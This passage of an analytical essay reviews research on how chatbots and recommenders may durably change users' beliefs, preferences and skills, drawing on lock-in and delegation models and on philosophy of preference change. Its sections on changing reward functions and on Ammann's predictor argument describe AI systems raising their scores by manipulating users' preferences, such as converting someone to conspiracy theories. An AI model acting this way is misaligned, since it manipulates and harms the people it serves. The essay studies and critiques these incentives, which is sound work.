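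These collections can't show how common such episodes are, because nobody knows how many people had one and didn't report it. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, drew on the medical records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one American centre and found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. That figure is probably too low, because it depends on clinicians asking about chatbots and recording the answers. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but some of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't measure how much illness ChatGPT causes.

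For 17 of the 28 patients, this was their first psychotic episode. Yet Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. In 18, it had apparently amplified existing symptoms. The illness could also lead to heavier chatbot use, as someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and talk to a chatbot for hours. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

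Delusions also involved new technology long before chatbots. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed radio or television was sending them personal messages. But a television doesn't reply, and the commentary accepts that a system that replies fluently may make such beliefs easier to form. If a chatbot mainly worsens an illness it didn't cause, taking it away might help someone recover but not end the episode on its own.

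### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies sometimes accidentally run a withdrawal test when they change or retire a chatbot that people have grown attached to. In February 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app. Many users complained that their companion had turned cold or become someone else, and some described grief. The following month, Luka let users who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

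OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes how the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after a backlash. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4o in February. Users who campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless".

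*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes some of their posts. One person wrote, "I am in full grief mode today", and wished for a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which they called Hugh. Another called the change traumatic because they had lost a "digital friend". These users evidently did not see another capable chatbot as a replacement. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) relates such losses to the idea of ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither fully present nor fully gone. This fits a companion app that still opens and remembers the user's name but no longer seems to be the same companion.

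These reports show that removing a companion doesn't immediately remove the attachment, but they don't show how long the attachment lasts, because OpenAI and Luka both restored the old version before anyone could learn whether it would fade. People protested in August 2025 and again in early 2026, but paying users had GPT-4o back for much of the time in between, so the protests aren't evidence of six months of grief without it. Luka reversed its change within weeks for users who had known the old Replika.

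Public posts are also a poor measure of how most users felt. People who barely noticed the change had no reason to write about it. Others may have hidden their distress because grief over a machine gets little social recognition, as *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out. Someone who stopped posting after a month might have recovered, found another companion or become embarrassed.

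A company that plans to retire a model could find out much more. It could ask volunteers about their attachment before the announcement, retire the model a few months earlier for a random half of them, and survey everyone each month until the rest lost access too. The surveys would need to ask whether people still wanted the old companion and whether they had replaced it, since using another chatbot might prolong or weaken that desire. Offering a conversation with the old model at the end would show how many still wanted to go back.

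## Mathematical models of beliefs and habits that cannot return

Few experiments follow people for more than a few months, so researchers use mathematical models to work out what years of AI use might do. A model can show which conditions would make a change irreversible, but not whether those conditions hold for real people. So far, researchers have mostly chosen simple assumptions without fitting them to data. The models are still useful because building one requires researchers to state what would make a change last and what would undo it.

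### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that rent control works. The developer trains the next version on millions of conversations, including hers, and that version tells her that rent control probably works. She treats this as a second opinion, although it partly reflects her own.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a model of this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. It has $N$ agents (one AI and $N-1$ people) who all try to estimate an unknown number $\mu$, such as the effect of rent control on the supply of housing. In every round, each agent makes a measurement that is right on average but has a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Each agent keeps two estimates. The private estimate $\hat\mu$ is the average of its own measurements. The aggregate belief $\hat\nu$ also includes what the agent has heard from others, and is the only estimate that others see.

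The model measures confidence as precision, which is one divided by the variance. After $t$ rounds, a private estimate has precision $p_t = t/\sigma^2$, so every new measurement adds the same amount. By Bayes' theorem, someone who combines independent estimates should add their precisions together and weight each estimate by its precision. The agents do this, but first multiply what they hear by how much they trust the source. If $q_{i,t}$ is the precision of agent $i$'s aggregate belief, then

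$$q_{i,t+1} = p_{t+1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\, q_{j,t}, \qquad \hat\nu_{i,t+1} = \frac{p_{t+1}\,\hat\mu_{i,t+1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\, q_{j,t}\,\hat\nu_{j,t}}{q_{i,t+1}}.$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s trust in agent $j$. A weight of 0 means ignoring $j$, 1 means accepting $j$'s confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. The agents mistakenly treat every report as new evidence, even though much of what they hear repeats their own earlier reports.

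The people in the model talk only to the AI. Suppose the AI trusts each person by $\lambda_1$ and each person trusts the AI by $\lambda_2$. With only three people, and the AI in the first row and column, the weights form the trust matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each further person adds one more row and column of the same kind.

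Writing $h_t$ for a person's confidence and $a_t$ for the AI's, the update rule becomes

$$h_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2 a_t, \qquad a_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1 h_t,$$

and putting the AI's equation into the person's gives

$$h_{t+2} = p_{t+2} + \lambda_2\, p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2\, h_t.$$

The last term is the person's own confidence from two rounds earlier, returned by the AI. This echo weakens with each return and dies out if $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is below the threshold of 1, and it grows if the product is above 1. With 100 users and one AI, trust of only 0.1 in each direction reaches the threshold, since $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$.

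The table follows from these equations. It gives one user's confidence as the number of measurements that would justify it.

| Rounds | Measurements made by everyone | User's confidence, trust 0.09 | User's confidence, trust 0.105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,050 | 240 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 520 | 29,000 |
| 200 | 20,200 | 1,100 | 4 million |

When trust is just above the threshold, each user soon becomes more confident than all the group's evidence could justify. Confidence eventually grows by 5% a round, while each round of measurements adds the same amount of evidence, so new evidence has less and less influence. After 100 rounds, a correction would need to be about 130 times as strong as one made at the start to have the same effect on the final belief.

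According to the theorem as printed, the private estimate $\hat\mu$ has no chance of converging to the truth above the threshold. This must be a slip, because a private estimate is a simple average of independent measurements and so converges to the truth whatever the AI does. The proof is about the aggregate belief $\hat\nu$, and the theorem makes sense only if it is about $\hat\nu$ too.

In the theorem, a belief is false if it doesn't converge exactly to the truth, even if it comes very close. With trust of 0.105, the group settles on a weighted average in which each round of measurements counts about 5% less than the one before. This is roughly as accurate as a plain average of the first 41 rounds, and with 100 people measuring, the typical error is about 2% of the error in a single measurement. The group is therefore nearly right, though far too confident. A serious mistake requires something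 the model leaves out, such as early evidence that misleads everyone in the same direction. The loop would then preserve that shared error long after better evidence arrived.

### What would break the loop

Lowering trust in the AI undoes this kind of lock-in much more easily than evidence does. If one user stops trusting the AI altogether, the echo disappears from the update rule and the user returns to an accurate private estimate in the next round. If everyone instead lowers their trust from 0.105 to 0.09 after 200 rounds, the inflated confidence shrinks by 10% a round, and after another 100 rounds the old belief makes up only about 6% of each person's view. So the belief is irreversible only while trust stays above the threshold.

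Real people probably wouldn't recover so neatly, because they don't keep a separate record of what they found out for themselves. Someone who has discussed politics with a chatbot for a year can't easily say which of her opinions she would have held anyway. So she might stop trusting the chatbot and still hold many of the opinions she got from it.

The main version of the model keeps trust fixed. Qiu and colleagues prove a similar result for trust that changes slowly, as long as it always stays above the threshold. Neither result covers users who lose trust in an AI after it turns out to be badly wrong, which would be the natural way for the loop to end.

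The threshold also depends on how trust changes with the number of users. If trust stayed at 0.1, a chatbot with a million users would be far above the threshold. But people discount large groups, and the researchers note that five friends may sway someone more than a poll of five million people. If the AI spreads a total trust of 1 across all its users, so that $\lambda_1 = 1/(N-1)$, the threshold becomes $\lambda_2 = 1$, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. This is a much stronger condition than the example with 100 users suggests, though some users may meet it on subjects they know nothing about.

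The model also has no outside checks. Real developers can train AI systems on evidence that doesn't come from users' opinions, and people can look things up. Qiu and colleagues leave open how these checks interact with the feedback loop. In their equations, extra evidence alone wouldn't prevent lock-in above the threshold, because the AI's own opinions, repeated back by users, would eventually outweigh it. A check would have to reduce trust or help the AI identify which opinions it had taught its users.

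### Simulated believers and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", also played by GPT-4.1-nano, which saw the group's opinions and stated its own view. The copies then updated their opinions. On all four topics, opinions that started spread across the scale gathered near one end of it.

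The simulation shows that such a loop can make language models agree, but not that it would make people agree. The instructions described the authority as having expertise and required the copies to take an "unambiguous stance" rather than call the issue complex. That alone could have pushed them towards an extreme. The simulation also introduced no new evidence, so it couldn't test for lock-in, which means resistance to correction.

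For evidence about people, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

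On this measure, diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. If the loop were narrowing what people think, it isn't obvious why it would do so with only one of the models. The researchers also looked for a sudden change in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model, since developers train new versions on more recent human data. The trend turned downward after all three switches. Among the most active users, all six measures of diversity suggested a decline after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

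The version results are the best evidence for the loop, though new versions differ from old ones in many ways besides being trained on more recent conversations. The diversity measure also captures what people talk about rather than what they believe. A user arguing for abortion and another arguing against it mention much the same concepts. Diversity could therefore fall because everyone is discussing the same election, even as their opinions move further apart. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

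### A small push towards relying on AI

Lock-in requires a whole group, but a lasting change could also arise in one person who uses AI for work. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model someone who repeatedly does the same kind of task. The person's skill $\theta$ runs from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the share of tasks they give to an AI whose skill is $\theta_a$. The two change together:

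$$\dot\theta = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\, p\,\theta\big],$$

$$\dot p = \kappa\, p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big].$$

A dot means the rate of change over time. In the skill equation, skill rises when people do tasks unaided and decays when they give tasks to the AI, at a speed set by $\Delta$. In the reliance equation, people give the AI more work when it makes smaller errors than they do, and less when it makes larger ones. How quickly they adjust depends on $\kappa$. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

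Suppose a translator is as good as the AI, with both at 0.5, and $\Delta = 2$, the paper's default. If she gives the AI 30% of her work, the bracket in the skill equation is $0.7 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so she improves. She is soon better than the AI, so she gives it less work, gets more practice and improves further. If she gives it 40%, the bracket is $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$, so her skill falls below the AI's and she gives it still more work.

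The model has two stable outcomes, high skill with no reliance and low skill with full reliance. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. At a skill of 0.5, the boundary is at a reliance of one third, so a busy month that raises the translator's reliance from 30% to 40% takes her across it. If her skill has dropped to 0.4 by the end of the month, the boundary is at about 24% (with the default $\kappa$ of 3), so she will still move toward low skill and full reliance even if she returns to 30%.

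This happens only because reliance responds to performance. If the translator gave the AI a fixed share of her work, her skill would have one stable level, $(1-p)/(1-p+\Delta p)$. At a share of 20%, her skill would settle at about 0.67 from any starting level above zero. She could then stop fixing the share without falling back to low skill, because she would be well inside the high-skill region. A temporary change in AI use could therefore have a lasting effect, whether it is a limit that helps her or an increase that harms her.

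With a more capable AI, more starting points lead to low skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out worse than the AI eventually performs worse than they would have without it, even if they do better for a time. In their calculations, this period of better performance can lengthen sharply as the AI improves, so a trial lasting a few weeks could find only benefits.

But the proof assumes that practice eventually makes the person better than the AI. If an AI outperforms any human at a task, people who always delegate it would lose their unaided skill without producing worse work. Whether the loss matters depends on what else they need the skill for, such as checking the AI.

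Huang and Vishnoi found the same two outcomes in several variations of the model. For example, if people learn something by studying the AI's work, the low-skill outcome moves above zero but doesn't disappear. People who overestimate the AI are more likely to end up there. Huang and Vishnoi describe the model as qualitative, so the one-third boundary isn't an estimate for any actual job. The main model treats relearning like learning for the first time, so real recoveries might be quicker.

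A direct test would follow many people for months, give them occasional tasks without AI to measure their skill, and record how much work they delegate to AI. If the model is right, some people who start with similar skill and reliance should end up with very different levels of both. If they all move towards the same levels, the boundary probably doesn't exist, or nobody in the sample was near it.

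### Polarisation that outlasts its cause

People can also keep a change going for one another. Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, simulated a small legislature of 100 members, split equally between two parties, who hold positions on ten issues. At first the parties don't differ on any issue. Members then meet at random. They usually move closer to someone similar to them and further away from someone too different. How different two members seem depends on

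$$\text{distance} = \beta \times \text{party difference} + (1-\beta) \times \text{issue difference},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of party identity. Another setting, $\alpha$, controls how little disagreement members tolerate.

As the researchers strengthened party identity, polarisation stayed low until a critical point and then rose sharply. Next, they started from a polarised legislature and weakened party identity. With very tolerant members ($\alpha = 0.1$), polarisation collapsed, but only after party identity had fallen far below the level that set polarisation off. With slightly less tolerant members ($\alpha = 0.3$), polarisation never collapsed, even when party identity was zero.

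In the formula, party identity first gave members a reason to move away from the other side. Once they had moved, the parties disagreed on the issues themselves, and that disagreement was enough to keep them apart after the effect of party identity was removed. This is the hysteresis described earlier. The less tolerant legislature has an extreme form of it, in which no weakening of party identity is enough to bring the parties back together.

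The researchers also introduced a common threat, such as a pandemic, as an eleventh issue on which everyone initially agreed. The threat brought the parties together when members gave it enough weight, but when they gave it too little, the parties divided over it as well. At intermediate weights, the outcome depended on how polarised the legislature already was, and partly on chance. In two runs with identical settings, only one legislature recovered.

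Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, found something similar in a different model. Their simulated society has two states, one with weak identities and mixed social ties and another with strong identities and uniform groups. Once the society has moved to the second state, restoring the earlier conditions does not readily bring back the first. Agreement between two models makes it seem less likely that the result is an accident of one set of equations, but both findings come from models rather than observations of real societies.

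A dean says in *The Tipping Point for Legislative Polarization*, a press release from Rensselaer, where several of the researchers work, that the research is designed to help by "predicting" when polarisation nears a tipping point. In the paper itself, however, Macy and colleagues make no claim to predictive accuracy. They have not calibrated the model, and they warn that it may not apply to voters or to hostility between parties. They also leave open whether changing Facebook's feed algorithm could reverse polarisation.

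If a society had passed such a tipping point, even switching the algorithm off for everyone might not bring it back.

### When changing people raises the score

The changes described so far were side effects, but training can also reward them. Developers increasingly train recommender systems to maximise engagement over a long period, and some preferences produce more engagement than others. A platform may have more videos for fans of one subject, or strong tastes may produce more clicks than mild ones. A system can therefore raise its score by shifting people's preferences towards those that produce more engagement, as well as by finding what they already like.

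*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a simple example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one scores −100 by his present preferences. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps gives

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

The total is positive whenever $H$ is more than 2, so a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him.

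In this example, the change is easy to reverse. Bob goes back to his old preferences as soon as the system stops showing him conspiracy theories, so he would pass a withdrawal test. But the scoring doesn't reward the system for stopping. A preference that isn't durable can still last for years if a system keeps renewing it.

Suppose a system can make one irreversible change to someone's preferences, and can then achieve higher average satisfaction than it ever could without the change. The paper proves that if the system plans far enough ahead, every optimal strategy includes making the change. This holds however large the initial loss, because the system has enough time to make up for it.

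Shortening the planning period removes some of this incentive, since the system no longer benefits from slow forms of influence. But it also encourages clickbait, because a system that ignores the future counts the immediate click and not the later loss of trust. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

Scoring the system by the preferences someone had at the start instead would give it no reward for changing them, but this fails in two ways. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developers record his preferences, the system will keep him believing them, even if he later has doubts. Scoring by initial preferences can also lead the system to change people. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, although he would hate the life.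 A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he is.

The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a flaw in each.

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | Making people easier to satisfy raises the score |
| Satisfaction by the person's final preferences | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays off even in one step |
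| Satisfaction by their initial preferences | People get stuck with views they would have outgrown, or miserable like Derek |
| Satisfaction by the preferences they would have had without the system | It can't help people improve on that path, and may still push them off it |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | There may be almost nothing useful it can do |
| Immediate satisfaction only | Clickbait pays off, and the system is less capable |
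| Satisfaction by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the set, and serving it can still lead people away from it |
| Only what all the person's possible preferences rate at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The last objective is the paper's own proposal. It allows influence that every version of a person would welcome, which might include good teaching. But Bob's two sets of preferences conflict over conspiracy theories, so in his case the system can only do nothing.

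In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a more practical approach, which was to predict how a recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it and penalise changes that stray too far from a "safe" baseline. One baseline was the user's initial preferences, which the researchers call crude because it treats all change as suspicious. The other was how preferences would shift if users saw randomly chosen content, as a stand-in for having no recommender.

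Random content isn't a neutral baseline, however, because in the researchers' simulation it also made users' preferences drift, in the opposite direction from the engagement-maximising systems. People without a recommender also don't see random posts; they ask friends, read a newspaper or go for a walk. The choice of baseline therefore partly determines which changes are blamed on the system.

The simulation illustrates the incentive. A recommender that planned ahead for engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and one that optimised only for the next click did so to a lesser degree. On the researchers' safety measure, the system that planned ahead scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a system with the penalty. The penalised system's better score is unsurprising, since its training discouraged the shifts that the measure counted. The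 users were also simulated, and their preferences changed according to rules the researchers had taken from earlier work. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that requiring approval from all of a person's possible preferences would often lead to inaction in practice. They would let AI systems influence preferences within limits. One limit is that the person should endorse what happened when they look back at the end. This limit alone has the same problem as relying on final preferences, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other limits, including one against manipulation, but someone still has to decide how much influence is too much.

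## Who can judge a changed preference

People are the obvious judges of whether an AI has changed their preferences too much, but they judge with the preferences it gave them. Suppose someone in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had no interest in an AI companion at first but wanted one after a month of warm conversations. If a button could restore their old indifference, they would have little reason to press it, because they would be giving up something they want. The change would be reversible, but it might still last for life.

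False beliefs are usually easier to judge, and so are preferences that people dislike having. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the term meta-preference for a preference about one's own current or future preferences. A man who keeps opening a companion app and wishes he didn't want to would press the button at once. His preference is harder to judge if his meta-preference has changed too, so that he wants the app and is glad he does.

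If we doubt his present judgment, we could ask what he thought before he changed, or what he would think if he knew everything relevant and had time to reflect. Philosophers have thought experiments that raise doubts about all three judgments, and the best-known ones don't involve AI.

### The Russian who binds his later self

Parfit (1973), in *Later Selves and Moral Principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he asks her to promise that she never will, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think that he no longer exists. In middle age he loses them and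 asks her to revoke the document.

Most people think that a person of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, but then orders a retreat, which they should obey. If a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, however, his begging for one doesn't release you, because addiction has clouded his judgement. The Russian is thinking clearly, so his wife can hold to her promise only if he is in some sense not the man she gave it to. Parfit finds this plausible. He thinks a person's identity over time consists largely of psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, which can weaken until it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self.

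In Parfit's 1973 version of the story, the young man calls the older one his "later self". When Parfit (1984) retold it in *Reasons and Persons*, he changed the phrase to "corrupted later self". The added word presupposes that the man changed for the worse, which is what the couple disagree about, since the older man may think he has simply grown up.

*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) objects that the wife's position fails whether or not the older man is a different self. Parfit accepts that people can bind only themselves. So if the older man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away his land, and if he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. Twenty years will have changed her too, so the promise may no longer bind her. And if losing his ideals amounts to the young man's death, she is a widow, but the document requires a wife's consent. Beck's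 more serious point is that the older man keeps many of the young man's memories, traits and projects, and presumably some of his right to release her.

Another problem with trusting the earlier self is that the socialist had earlier selves too, so his verdict has no special authority just because it is earlier. At fifteen he may have looked forward to owning the estate, and he could have made someone promise to protect it from any future socialist, including himself. Similarly, an AI system that won someone over to a cause on Monday could help them draft a binding commitment to it on Tuesday.

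A person's earlier judgement does count when their later judgement is clouded. A woman might ask her sister to keep the password to her companion app, then call one lonely night and plead for it. The sister can reasonably refuse. But if the woman asks again every few weeks, calmly and with reasons, refusing starts to look like controlling her life.

### The fox who stops wanting the grapes

In *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, Elster (2016) starts from the fable of a starving fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green. A utilitarian who judges outcomes by how well they satisfy people's wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he thinks they are sour. Elster replies that the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he won't get any, so his preference is a poor justification for leaving him without. He calls a preference adaptive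 when it adjusts in this way to the available options.

The fable leaves open whether the fox has changed his beliefs or his desires. If he has a false belief about the grapes, one taste would correct it. But he might have stopped wanting grapes. Then he has made no mistake, and learning more about grapes need not change his mind. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* explains that a utilitarianism based on satisfying preferences is neutral between changing the world to suit a preference and changing the preference to suit the world. A recommender that converts Bob to conspiracy theories because this raises his satisfaction relies on the same neutrality.

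Adjusting to one's circumstances can also be wise. Someone who can no longer run may set out to love swimming, and Stoics and Buddhists recommend deliberately training one's desires. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that the problematic cases involve covert influence, a cause that works only if the person is unaware of it. Aesop's fox could hardly go on despising the grapes if he saw why he despised them, whereas the swimmer knows what she is doing. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument fails to show anything wrong with preferences formed through covert influence.

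A cause that someone never noticed often seems harmless. A man may love a hymn because his grandmother sang it before he could talk, and he would probably love it more if he found out. This suggests asking whether a preference would survive if the person learned where it came from. It passes this test only if the person accepts the explanation and still endorses the preference. The test can be hard to apply, since most users of the biased autocomplete denied that it had affected them.

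Another check is to lower the vine so that the fox can reach the grapes. If he then wants them immediately, his indifference depended on their height. If he has eaten grapes all summer and still prefers figs, his preference rests on experience and is unlikely to reverse. Here the preference that reverses easily is the less trustworthy one, so reversibility is not a reliable sign that a change in preference was harmless.

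The AI version of the fox might be a man who moves to a new city, makes no friends, talks to a chatbot every evening and concludes that human company is overrated. He would look like a success in a satisfaction survey. Finding out whether he means what he says about human company would require giving him a real chance of friendship, which is much harder than running a survey.

### The choice to become a vampire

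The philosopher L. A. Paul opens *Transformative Experience* (2014) by asking readers to imagine that they could become vampires. The change is painless and permanent. Their friends have already become vampires and say that they love their new lives and would never go back, but that no human can understand what it is like. Paul argues that people normally make big decisions by imagining how each option would turn out for them, which they can't do here. Becoming a vampire would also change what they care about, so their present preferences are a poor guide to whether they would like it. She thinks having a first child is similar.

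The vampire case undermines the idea of a fully informed judge. To know what it is like to be a vampire, the judge would have to become one, and would then judge with a vampire's tastes. Giving the judge vivid memories of both lives doesn't obviously help, because deciding how much weight to give each memory is part of the judgment.

Franklin and colleagues raise a related objection to defining a person's real interests as what that person would prefer with full information, calm reflection and no pressure, as economists and philosophers often do. This definition favours calm over emotion, which is itself a meta-preference that the person may not share. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

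The friends' enthusiasm is weaker evidence than it sounds, too. Let $E$ be the fact that someone endorses a change afterwards. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid E)}{P(\text{bad} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{good})}{P(E \mid \text{bad})}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that good and bad changes are equally common, and that 95% of people endorse a good change afterwards but 90% also endorse a bad one, because the change itself makes them approve of it. An endorsement then raises the chance that the change was good from 50% to only about 51%. Regret is stronger evidence: since 5% regret a good change and 10% a bad one, the chance that a regretted change was bad is 67%. The pattern holds whenever nearly everyone approves of how they have changed. This is a reason to take complaints from former users of companion apps more seriously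 than their small number might suggest, and to give less weight to high ratings from current users.

Paul suggests choosing based on whether one wants to discover what the new life and its new preferences are like, a question people can answer in advance. Franklin and colleagues allow for such answers with the idea of preference-change preferences, which are preferences about how one's preferences form. Before the month of chats began, participants in the warm-chatbot trial could have said whether they would accept coming to want an AI companion because a researcher had made the model friendlier. The trial couldn't have influenced that answer, and they wouldn't have needed to imagine the outcome to give it.

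I expect many people would say no to that and yes to a friend who gradually wins them over to opera. But answers given in advance can be too cautious and rule out changes the person would have been right to welcome. They may also reflect the influence of the last AI the person used. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

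### Ammann's value change problem

Nora Ammann researches AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, and her argument focuses on the process by which values change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to steer them. She concludes that AI must neither cause illegitimate changes nor block legitimate ones, which rules out the simple policy of freezing everyone's values as they are.

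**Values are malleable.** In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) counts something as a change of values only if it could have gone differently. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist or to believe in a strong state that keeps the peace, and nothing in the child determines which. She also argues that people keep meeting situations they have never considered, such as artificial wombs, so they can't already have values about all of them.

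One objection is that only shallow values change. On this view, someone who comes to love poetry has found a new source of pleasure, which they valued all along. Ammann answers that one can always invent a deeper value to explain any change, so the theory stops predicting anything. I think she is right, and the point matters because a fixed deep value would provide the standard for judging changed preferences that the thought experiments failed to supply. But a value as general as pleasure is a poor standard, because it wouldn't even count against a cult that kept its members happy.

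**Some changes are legitimate and others are not.** Ammann's examples all end with someone loving jazz, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how the person got there. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, suspects he is missing something, and listens for weeks until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann's criterion is how far the person directs the process and can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have gone home at any time, whereas Elsa may have chosen her first meeting freely but little after that.

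If a friend slipped a safe pill into Elsa's tea that made her love jazz and did nothing else, most people would still object that nobody asked her. So the premise holds even against a sceptic who says her cult case seems wrong only because cults are harmful in other ways. It doesn't settle how to classify the many cases in between.

**AI can steer these changes.** In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann argues that a system that predicts what people want can improve its predictions by changing what they want. An assistant that orders someone's dinner would guess right more often if it narrowed their tastes until they always asked for a burger and fries. In a comment on the essay, a researcher from the earlier work on penalising induced preference shifts disputes this emphasis, arguing that most recommender systems optimise for the next click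 and that clickbait can make people less predictable later. The commenter also thinks the problem would remain even if every company meant well, since no one knows how to specify which changes are legitimate. Ammann largely agreed, and added that some of the pressure towards predictability comes from the commercial setting, not from prediction alone.

The experiments on chatbots and feeds support only a modest version of this premise. They show AI shifting attitudes and some wishes. The stronger warnings depend on AI also changing what people care about most, and the experiments provide much less evidence of that.

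### Problems with being able to correct the course

Ammann's criterion can be applied while the person has changed only a little, which is an advantage over any verdict given at the end. But it is hard to apply to one of her own examples, which she finds ambiguous. Finley has no view on jazz until a recommender system shows video after video about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced the change, but Finley didn't set out to love jazz either, and the system may have exploited compulsive habits.

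I think it is worse than ambiguous, because the endorsement difficulty comes back. Finley can stop watching at any time but never wants to. Suppose the feed raises Finley's interest by 4 points a week on a scale from 0 to 100, and Finley would object to any change of more than 5 points. After 15 weeks, the total is 60 points. Finley would have refused that change at the outset, but each weekly change was too small to object to, so being able to stop did not prevent it. A record of what Finley wanted in the first week, shown again every few months, would at least reveal the total change.

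The criterion can also be too strict. A reader of Ammann's essays compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Medical training and parenthood are a bit like that, and people who enter them freely don't seem to have been changed illegitimately just because they can't turn back. Ammann sees the appeal of this objection, but she worries that relying on what an ideal future self would accept gives too much authority to a self that nobody can consult. She accepts that her standard will sometimes forbid good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless everyone could back out.

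The other gap in Ammann's account concerns children, who direct very little of their own upbringing, though most of it is surely legitimate. She wants to test the account on parenting and education next. A natural repair is to ask whether an upbringing leaves the child able to question it later. Legitimacy would then depend less on controlling the process and more on being able to examine the result.

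### Whether AI is special

A common objection to singling out AI is that something shapes every preference. Parents, friends, advertisers and employers all change what people want, and a person who joins a new group often takes on its values without anyone calling it manipulation.

The reply is right that there is no untouched set of preferences for AI to spoil, so "the AI caused it" isn't a complaint by itself. But the difference between Daniel and Elsa remains even though both were shaped by something. Many influences on people are already bad, such as leaders who stir up hatred of foreigners for their own ends. That is a reason to judge those influences by the same standard, and it doesn't justify adding more.

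AI differs from most friends in ways that matter to the standard, though advertisers and propagandists share some of them. If a friend talks you into liking opera, you can talk the friend out of it, and the friend has other reasons to care how your life goes. A company can adjust one system using millions of conversations and reward it for changing people's preferences in ways that suit the company. These are differences of degree, and a chatbot without them may deserve no more suspicion than a persuasive book.

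### Whether a good change has to be reversible

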